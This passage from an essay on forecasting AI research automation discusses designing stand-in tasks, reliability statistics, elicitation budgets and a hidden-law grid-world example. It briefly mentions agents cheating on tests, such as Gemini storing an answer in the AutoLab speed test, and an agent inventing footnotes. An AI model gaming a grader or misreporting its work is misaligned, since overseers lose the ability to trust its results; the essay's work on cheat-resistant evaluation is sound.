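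When the simulator lacked some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting, which cost more. A tester who used the defaults might have wrongly concluded that the 5.5 models could not cope with a faulty simulator.

To check for this, a tester can raise the budget in steps until the score stops rising. Changing the prompt needs more care, because a prompt can give away the hard part of the task. If the agent is told to look for missing physics, a pass no longer shows that it would have thought to look. Sotala's change to his sliding puzzle was fairer, because Claude still had to come up with the method.

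When an agent fails a task, a sceptic can always suggest that a better prompt would have worked. Testers can't disprove this, but they can report how hard they tried to get the agent to succeed, so that readers can judge whether more effort would have helped.

### An unreliable ability

Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for a task of *t* steps

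chance of success = *p*^*t*

and the chance falls to 50% when *t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*. This is the same 50% standard that METR uses, with steps in place of hours.

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

If an agent's success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, it can go from almost never finishing the task to finishing it more often than not, which can look like a new ability.

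In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out this relation and tested whether models follow it. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This took no planning or outside knowledge. When they answered without reasoning, most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

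The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the task caused part of the decline. When they inserted mistakes, accuracy fell further. Larger models also showed this effect, but models that reasoned before answering did not. When models had to do all the steps in one answer, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

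The simple formula therefore overestimates how well a model will do when its mistakes lead to more mistakes, and underestimates how well an agent will do when it can repair them, as agents do in software projects with good tests.

A tester can look for unreliability by varying the length of the task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time should finish ten steps 82% of the time and 100 steps 13% of the time. If its success drops much more suddenly than that, as Claude's did between seven and eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation.

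### A missing ability

An agent that solves none of 20 held-out tasks looks incapable, but 20 is a small number. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. By the usual 95% standard, a tester rules out any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The agent would have to fail about 60 tasks in a row to lower the limit to 5%, and about 300 to lower it to 1%.

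The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks are really four puzzles with five near-copies each, the result may be worth little more than four failures, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 53%. Testing more models on the same tasks also adds less evidence than it seems to, because five models that fail the same puzzle may all be failing for the same reason. A reader of *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* pointed out that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have improved.

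A success rate of 14% could mean that the agent always solves one task in seven and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task on about one attempt in seven. If a program can check the answers, the second agent is very useful, since 20 independent attempts give it about a 95% chance of solving any given task. Extra attempts don't help the first agent. A tester needs to run each task several times to tell the two apart.

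Long tasks can hide an agent's ability. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so it will probably fail 20 times in a row. The final test should therefore use short tasks.

If the agent still fails hundreds of short, sound and clearly presented tasks with a generous budget, it probably lacks the ability. Even then, the missing ability delays research automation only if research needs it in that form. For example, an agent that can't keep track of a game board unaided can write a program to do it. A lack of research taste would be harder to work around, because nobody has written a program that supplies it.

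### Failures that agents have overcome

Critics have often taken failures at simple tasks as signs of a deep limit. Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (2025) describes giving an OpenAI model a variant of chess that left the game unchanged. The model reasoned for 28 seconds and then wrote 1,406 words that treated it as new. The next trial was an even simpler variant, "90-degree tic-tac-toe". Agents have since overcome many of the failures that critics pointed to, at least in part:

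| Failure | When critics cited it | When models overcame it | How | What agents could do in research around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | Mid-2024 | Largely within four months | Longer reasoning (o1-preview) | Beat experts at two-hour engineering tasks, but lost badly with 32 hours |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 to 2024 | December 2024 | Longer reasoning, heavy computation and some practice (o3) | The same |
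| Sliding tiles | April 2025 | The same month, but only with code | Writing a search program | Probably a little more |
| Tic-tac-toe | January to April 2025 | August 2025, in single games | Longer reasoning (GPT-5) | Beat older methods in 1 of 15 attempts at published research problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | By November 2026 | Longer reasoning and probably practice | Did all the engineering for two open-ended questions, but reviewers rejected both papers |
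| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | A newer model and a better memory (GPT-6 Astra) | Fully met scientists' standards on none of 15 problems |

The failures did not predict slow progress on the tests themselves. Only ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for years, and even there GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 75.7% came in the same year. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* had given language models only a 10% chance of reaching 85% on their own before systems that combined them with other software did. About six months later, o3 scored 87.5% with a great deal of computation. By then, o1-preview had done much better on the block puzzles, including the disguised ones, and a note added at the top of the post called this a significant reason to think that language models can reason generally.

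The failures did not predict slow progress in engineering either. Within two years of losing badly to experts given 32 hours, agents could do all the engineering for an open-ended question. Anyone who had concluded from lost games of tic-tac-toe that agents would never do this was wrong. They would have been right to expect that nobody would fully automate AI research by late 2026, but many people expected that without ever watching a model play tic-tac-toe.

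Passing the tests was also a poor guide to research ability. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case because it took both kinds of test. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but none of its 15 papers fully met the scientists' strict standards.

Much the same happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't easily answer by searching the web. On an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who develops tests at Epoch, said that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer half of such questions to have far larger effects on the economy and society. His colleague Greg Burnham thought people had expected too much of the test. In his view, a high score shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, but the test was never meant to show how much the model would help a working scientist.

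The table is biased because it includes only failures that agents later overcame. To learn how often a failure reflects a lasting limit, someone would have to list all the failures critics cited in, say, 2024 and count how many agents still show. Poor research judgement would probably be one of them.

### Practice or general progress

Sceptics think the models passed because companies trained them on tasks like those in the tests. On this view, each pass shows that models can be trained to do a particular kind of task, and the next unfamiliar task will expose the same weakness. Optimists think the limits were never fundamental and that models are getting better at reasoning in general.

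Both sides claim that the record supports them. In the comments on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a critic told Sotala that people should be wary of making new predictions about what language models can't do, because so many earlier ones have failed. Sotala replied that, since the first language models, people have said that these systems apply stored patterns and don't truly reason, and in his view every new model has confirmed this. He said people have repeatedly been wrong to hope that the latest scores show something more.

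Neither version of the record settles much, because neither side said clearly enough in advance what would count against it. One reader did say he would judge Sotala's observations by whether they still held in late 2025, or perhaps in the first half of 2026. He thought the failures might resemble optical illusions, which a model could learn to work around with longer training in reasoning. Models had solved some of the puzzles by those dates, but there is no known systematic retest of Sotala's whole list.

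Hidden tests in very different fields would be better evidence. Burnham suggested keeping one for dull office work and another for video games, and watching whether both scores rise together. Both should rise if reasoning is improving in general, but if practice explains the passes, training for one kind of task should raise that score and barely move the other. But Burnham noted that a company might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of the hidden tests. Using ten unrelated tests would make such accidents matter less.

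Disguised versions of tests that models have already passed can also help. If a model has learned only the familiar version, its score should drop sharply when the names and setting change. o1-preview's improvement on the disguised block puzzles supports the optimists, although those puzzles were public too. Inkling 2 Small did well on the first two versions of ARC-AGI but failed at the unfamiliar games in the third, which supports the sceptics.

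For research automation, the two explanations differ most in what they predict about questions that no program can grade. Companies can generate millions of puzzles with checkable answers, but they have no such supply of good research questions. If the passes came mainly from practice, agents should keep improving on scored tasks and lag behind on open-ended ones. The results from 2026 fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if open-ended research were simply harder and agents were going to become capable of it later. To find out which is true, human reviewers would have to judge papers by successive models on new open-ended questions, and see whether the papers improve in years when nobody has found a way to train models for such work.

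## How to choose a stand-in task

To choose a stand-in task, a tester breaks research into kinds of work, picks the kind most likely to hold automation back, builds tasks that require that kind of work, and writes down before testing what a pass or a failure would mean.

### Break research into kinds of work

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and how much of it AI might take over within five years. He sorted their answers into the kinds of work below. The interviewees suggested some of the tests, and Owen showed them the others.

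| Kind of work | How hard to automate, as seen in 2024 | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning, such as choosing a direction | Harder | Improve a large project's main score by any method |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Suggest follow-ups to a set of results |
| Writing a first working version | Easier | Give an existing model "sparse attention" and retrain it |
| Making a system more efficient | Unclear | Keep improving a dataset so that it trains a better model |
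| Debugging | Easier | Fix a timing error in code for graphics processors |
| Organising training across many machines | Unclear | None suggested |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | Notice that a run has gone wrong and propose a fix |
| Analysing results | Harder | Predict large-scale behaviour from existing small experiments |

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Sparse attention saves computation by skipping many pairs of words.

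The interviewees spent most of their time on engineering and debugging. Planning took little time, but six of the eight stressed its importance, because a badly chosen topic can spoil the whole project.

Owen picked the attention and debugging tasks to be hard for the agents of 2024 but close to what they could do. Six interviewees thought agents that could do one or both would make a substantial difference to their work, but they disagreed about how much. One, who had spent at least a month on different versions of sparse attention, said an agent that could carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of his time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. So if a tester asks only one researcher how much automating a task would help, the answer may mostly reflect that researcher's job.

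Only two of the eight interviewees expected agents to carry out whole experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Those two were closest, since agents could do all the engineering for an open-ended question by mid-2026. The interviewees' ranking has also held up fairly well. When Lin and colleagues tested agents on researchers' real requests, the agents did better at coding than at designing experiments. But they were as bad at running experiments as at designing them, though the interviewees had expected part of running them to be easy.

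Listing kinds of work separately can hide the links between them. An odd result may come from a bug or a wrong hypothesis, and a researcher has to work out which before deciding what to do next. One interviewee doubted that handing over the coding would help with truly new work, because writing the code himself showed him every decision he would later need to question. So an agent could pass a separate test for each kind of work and still fail when it has to move between them.

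Epoch AI's 2026 catalogue divides research much more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Economists usually take task lists from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, but its descriptions are too vague here. One task it gives for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch split a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It made especially fine divisions in work that needs taste, because people disagree most about that work.

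Epoch also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). Anthropic's index of AI-led research uses the same scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at level 3, where AI does large parts under close direction, or level 4, where it does most of a task from a broad request. None of it was at level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to produce such ratings, so another company's figures might not be comparable.

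The low ratings on individual tasks are more useful than the average for choosing a test, because they suggest where agents still depend on people. But the catalogue describes how people do research. Epoch points out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos for one another, and that they could make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

### Find the work that will hold automation back

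The hours researchers spend on each kind of work matter for predicting how much AI will speed them up, but full automation requires AI to take over every essential kind. The most time-consuming work is therefore not always the best to test. In an example with invented dates, if AI takes over coding in 2026, monitoring in 2027, analysis in 2029 and the choice of directions in 2033, full automation comes in 2033. If coding took until 2028, that date would stay the same unless the delay also slowed progress on the rest.

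The bottleneck in AI research changes as AI improves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produced so much code at Anthropic that human review became the bottleneck. After that, a test of whether agents can review code as reliably as people do would be much more useful than another test of how well they write it.

In late 2026, judgement about experiments is a good candidate for what will hold automation back. It includes deciding which experiments to run, what result would count against an idea, and when to give the idea up. Agents did this poorly in both of the projects that Africa and Nguyen reviewed, although the agents' code ran. But nobody can be sure which weakness will last longest, so a tester should pick two or three kinds of work and review the choice every few months.

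In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a different rule, which is to look for *canaries*, milestones that many other milestones depend on. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, draw an arrow from each one to those it helps bring about, and count the arrows leaving each. When AI reaches a milestone with many outgoing arrows, several others may soon follow.

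Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for human-level AI. They asked 25 experts what deep learning could not yet do and turned the answers into more than 30 milestones. They drew the arrows themselves, so they call the result preliminary. Two milestones had the most arrows:

- *Symbol-like representations* means breaking down what a system perceives into separate concepts that it can reuse. Grammar and mathematical reasoning were among the abilities that they expected to depend on this.
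- *Flexible memory* means storing knowledge in a form that the system can find again and update. They expected it to help with continual learning and with tasks where the reward comes long after the action.

Models have since become very good at grammar and mathematics, but symbol-like representations would have given little warning as a canary because they are hard to detect from a model's behaviour. Observers saw the later milestones first. Flexible memory looks like a better canary. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it had a better record of earlier moves. But the software around the model provided that memory, and continual learning had still not followed.

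A canary is an ability whose arrival suggests that progress may soon speed up on many fronts, while a bottleneck is an ability that agents still need before research can be fully automated. Some abilities could be both. If agents became reliable at checking their own results, they could work for much longer without people, and until then a research company could hardly dismiss its staff.

### Build tasks that need that work

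In 2023 METR asked the public for tasks to test agents on. By early 2024 it was offering three times what it would cost to have a person do the task, and more for tasks that filled a gap. Someone who wrote a good task that took an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour could earn $3,000, or perhaps $4,500 with a bonus. METR wanted tasks that took a professional at least six hours, and some that took more than 20. It marked the call as out of date in March 2024, and six hours is now short for the best agents, but several of its requirements are still useful:

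- Agents should get stuck for different reasons on different tasks. If every task needed a web browser, a small improvement in browsing could raise all the scores at once.
- The tasks should be spread evenly from easy to hard, so that gradual progress shows up as a gradual rise in the score.
- The score should run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success.
- The difficulty should stay the same over time, even if someone publishes software that does most of the work.
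- Someone other than the task's writer should try it first and look for unclear instructions, missing files and shortcuts.

Newman's 2023 criteria are more about what passing a task shows. He wanted milestones to measure what people care about instead of a convenient substitute, and to have no *degenerate solutions*, which satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. For example, a publisher released a book written by a computer program in 1984, but it attracted interest only because a program had written it. Similarly, an agent could get a change accepted into a software project by correcting a spelling mistake, which would show little about its engineering ability.

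He preferred real work that someone needs, such as fixing a given share of the open problems in public software projects, with the projects' maintainers deciding which fixes to accept. But he saw that once agents had fixed the easy problems, only hard ones would remain, so the score could stay flat while agents improved. A tester could freeze the list on a given day, but then people's solutions would gradually leak into training data.

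The criteria differ mainly in which mistake they guard against:

| | METR | Newman | Cremer and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake to avoid | Trusting a score that a bug or a memorised answer produced | Taking a pass as proof of an ability it didn't need | Tracking progress that leads nowhere important |
| Preferred evidence | Long computer tasks with a graded score | Work with real economic value | Abilities that unlock many others |
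| Main weakness | Favours questions with clear answers | Real work changes as agents improve | Hard to observe, and the map may be wrong |

A tester can use the canary method to choose an ability, Newman's criteria to check that a task really needs it, and METR's criteria to build the task. But the two sets of criteria are hard to satisfy together. METR acknowledges in its notes that research questions based on a set of documents may be difficult to make hard enough without making the grading subjective. A tester who insists on quick, reliable scores tends to end up with tidy tasks.

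Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this is why benchmarks are poor leading indicators of job automation. Its main example is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, which took experts an average of seven hours each. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after GDPval came out, but AI's economic effects were still small.

The argument is stronger than its GDPval example. A leading indicator is supposed to move before the thing it predicts, and companies take time to change how they work, so small effects a few months later don't show that GDPval was wrong. AI research better supports the point about tidy tasks, because agents there have scored very well on games with fixed goals and badly when scientists judged their papers.

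Epoch's alternative is to take three tasks from one's own job, spend 30 to 60 minutes getting agents to do each, and forecast when they will succeed. The essay's author did this in February 2026, counting a task as done only if the result was good enough to use:

| Task | What the agent produced | Forecast chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
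| Write an article about survey results | A readable draft with so many faults that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | The text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The article task allowed two rounds of feedback, about 40 comments in all. Moving an article is dull and takes a person about two hours, but the agents were worse at this than at any other task. A benchmark designer might not have thought to include it.

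These tests are closer to a real job, and the dated forecasts are useful because they can turn out to be wrong. But an hour is not much time for elicitation, and the judge knew that an AI had done the work. The author also warns that people may move on to other work once AI can do these tasks. For example, if Claude learned to prepare better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

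AI researchers could use the same method on projects they have finished but not published. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to combine it with scored tasks, for example by running the scored tasks every month and a few real projects twice a year. If the scores keep rising but results on the projects don't improve, the scored tasks are no longer good stand-ins.

The tester should write all the tasks first and then choose at random which to publish, so that the held-out tasks are a fair comparison with the published ones. It also helps to keep some held-out tasks unused for later years, in case the ones she has used leak.

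A researcher choosing a stand-in task also needs results from people who have tried it. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting these beside the AI scores, along with time horizons at several success rates, such as 50% and 80%. The people should have the same tools and instructions as the agents. If skilled people also fail, the task may be broken, or it may be much harder than the research it stands in for.

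A researcher can make cheating harder by keeping the grading program on a separate machine and creating the test data only after the agent has submitted its answer. She should still read a sample of the submissions that pass. Gemini's stored answer in the AutoLab speed test was technically correct, so a program that checked only the answer and the time would have accepted it.

Even a well-protected task may soon become too easy. In one benchmark, an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. METR therefore liked tasks whose difficulty a tester could adjust, for example by removing hints or by starting the agent on a computer with broken software. One of Owen's interviewees suggested dividing a large task into about 15 graded steps,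 which would show progress before any agent could finish all of them.

### Write down what each result would mean

Before testing, a forecaster should record how likely she thinks a pass is if automation is near and if it is not, since her likelihood ratios depend on these two numbers. Here are three invented tasks for someone who starts with a 20% chance that full automation is within two years:

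| Task | Chance of a pass if near | Chance of a pass if not near | Chance that automation is near, after a pass | Chance that automation is near, after a failure | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% | 0.006 bits |
| Hard but near | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% | 0.17 bits |
| Almost the target itself | 50% | 1% | 93% | 11% | 0.23 bits |

The last column uses the same measure as the hidden-rule games, the average drop in uncertainty. If an event has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

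uncertainty = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At an estimate of 20%, the forecaster's uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The agent passes the hard-but-near task 51% of the time, which raises her estimate to 37% and her uncertainty to 0.95 bits. It fails 49% of the time, which lowers her estimate to 2% and her uncertainty to 0.14 bits. Her average uncertainty after the test is 0.51 × 0.95 + 0.49 × 0.14, or about 0.55 bits, so she expects to gain about 0.17 bits. That gain comes from the failures, since a pass moves her estimate closer to 50% and makes her less certain.

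The too-easy task is nearly useless because an agent will probably pass it either way. A failure would be informative but would occur only about 4% of the time.

By this measure, the best of the three is the task that is almost the target, such as running a small AI company's research for a month without human help. Almost no agent would manage that unless automation was near, so a pass would be very strong evidence. But the measure doesn't account for when the evidence arrives. Agents would probably start to pass such a task only shortly before full automation, too late for a government that needs two years to set up safeguards.

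The almost-target task would also miss many cases where automation is near. Of 1,000 hypothetical forecasts, 200 are made when automation is near. The almost-target task gives no alarm in 100 of those 200, while the hard-but-near task misses only 10.

The price of the hard-but-near task is false alarms. Agents would pass it in 320 of the 800 cases where automation is more than two years away, compared with 8 for the almost-target task. Whether that price is worth paying depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose each missed warning does *m* times as much harm as a false alarm. The total harm is then

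- 10*m* + 320 with the hard-but-near task
- 100*m* + 8 with the almost-target task

The hard-but-near task is better if *m* is more than about 3.5. If *m* is above 48, preparing at once without waiting for a test is better still, because preparing in all 1,000 cases misses nothing, although it causes 800 false alarms. The too-easy task is not the best choice at any value of *m*. Some of the 320 false alarms would also be useful early warnings, since automation might be three years away instead of two.

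Forecasters will choose different values for the two probabilities. Each forecaster should write down her own values before seeing the result, so that the same result can change their forecasts by different amounts without anyone changing afterwards how much it counts.

The record should also specify what counts as a pass, which harness and budget the agent gets, how to treat cheating, and when the prediction expires. The stages of Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario were too vague to hold Erdil to the probabilities he had given. An example of a borderline result would help. The forecasters should agree in advance, for instance, whether a pass counts if a person had to restart the agent.

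If a test is meant to guide decisions, its users should also say what they will do if an agent passes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes ways to track research automation, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their own figures. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has said what value would lead it to limit the use of AI in research. Without a threshold, a company can always find a reason to treat the latest figure as acceptable.

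### An example: a grid world with a hidden law

Suppose a tester wants to know whether agents can plan experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. She builds a world of eight by eight cells. Each cell is empty, red, blue or yellow, and all the cells change together, one step at a time, according to a law that the agent doesn't know. This is one possible law, where a cell's neighbours are the cells directly above, below and beside it:

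- An empty cell with exactly two red neighbours turns red.
- A red cell with no red neighbours turns blue.
- A yellow cell freezes its whole row, so that nothing in the row changes.

The agent can run 40 experiments. In each one it fills in a starting grid and sees the grid after one step. These two rows, with empty rows above and below them, show why the choice of experiments matters:

| Experiment | Before | After one step |
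|---|---|---|
| No yellow cell | R · R · · · · · | B R B · · · · · |
| A yellow cell at the far end | R · R · · · · Y | R · R · · · · Y |

An agent that never tried a distant yellow cell could explain all its other results perfectly and still have the wrong law.

After its experiments, the agent writes a simulator, a program that predicts what happens to any starting grid. The tester runs the simulator on 200 new grids and counts the ones it gets completely right. Every new grid has at least one row that changes and one that a yellow cell freezes, so a program that always predicts no change scores zero. A score of 90% counts as a pass.

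The third rule makes random experiments much less informative. Without it, a cell's outcome would depend only on its own colour and its four neighbours' colours, which gives 4⁵ or 1,024 possible situations. Forty grids of 64 cells contain 2,560 cells, so an agent could fill the grids at random, see roughly 92% of the situations, and copy the outcomes into a table without forming a hypothesis. With the third rule, about 90% of the rows in a random grid contain a yellow cell and stay frozen, so the agent has to design its grids to learn much from them.

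For the held-out copies, a program can assemble many laws from a stock of conditions, effects and exceptions. The tester publishes some and keeps at least 60 hidden, enough to rule out a success rate above about 5% if an agent fails them all. Some of the hidden laws should use parts that appear in none of the published ones. Otherwise, an agent could pass because it had practiced on the published laws. The tester also pays programmers to try a sample of the laws with the same tools and 40 experiments.

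The hidden law runs on another computer, which returns only the finished grids. The tester creates the 200 new grids after the agent submits its simulator. If the agent fails, the record of its experiments helps her see where it went wrong. It may have chosen uninformative grids, drawn the wrong conclusion from informative ones, or found the law but made a mistake in the program.

The task covers only part of the work that Owen's interviewees described:

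| Kind of work | Does the grid world test it? |
|---|---|
| High-level planning | No, because the tester chose the question |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Yes |
| Writing a first working version | Partly, because the simulator is a small program |
| Making a system more efficient | No |
| Debugging | Yes, when the simulator disagrees with an experiment |
| Organising training across many machines | No |
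| Monitoring training runs | No, because each experiment ends at once |
| Analysing results | Partly, because the results contain no random variation |

It also leaves out reading other people's work and explaining the result to colleagues.

The best agents of late 2026 would probably pass this version of the grid world, so it is likely too easy to serve as a warning sign. They had already done very well at finding short card-game rules and at ARC-AGI-3's games. A tester should run a small pilot with the best agents available and make the laws harder until most attempts fail. She could have each cell ignore the law one time in 20, so that the agent must repeat experiments to tell an effect from chance. She could also give the cells an invisible property such as heat, build laws from many weak effects, or charge more for larger grids so that the agent has to decide how much each answer is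 worth.

None of these changes would test high-level planning. For that, she would have to give the agent several worlds and a vague aim, let it decide what was worth finding out, and ask people to judge its choice. The task would then be much closer to research, but a program could no longer grade it.
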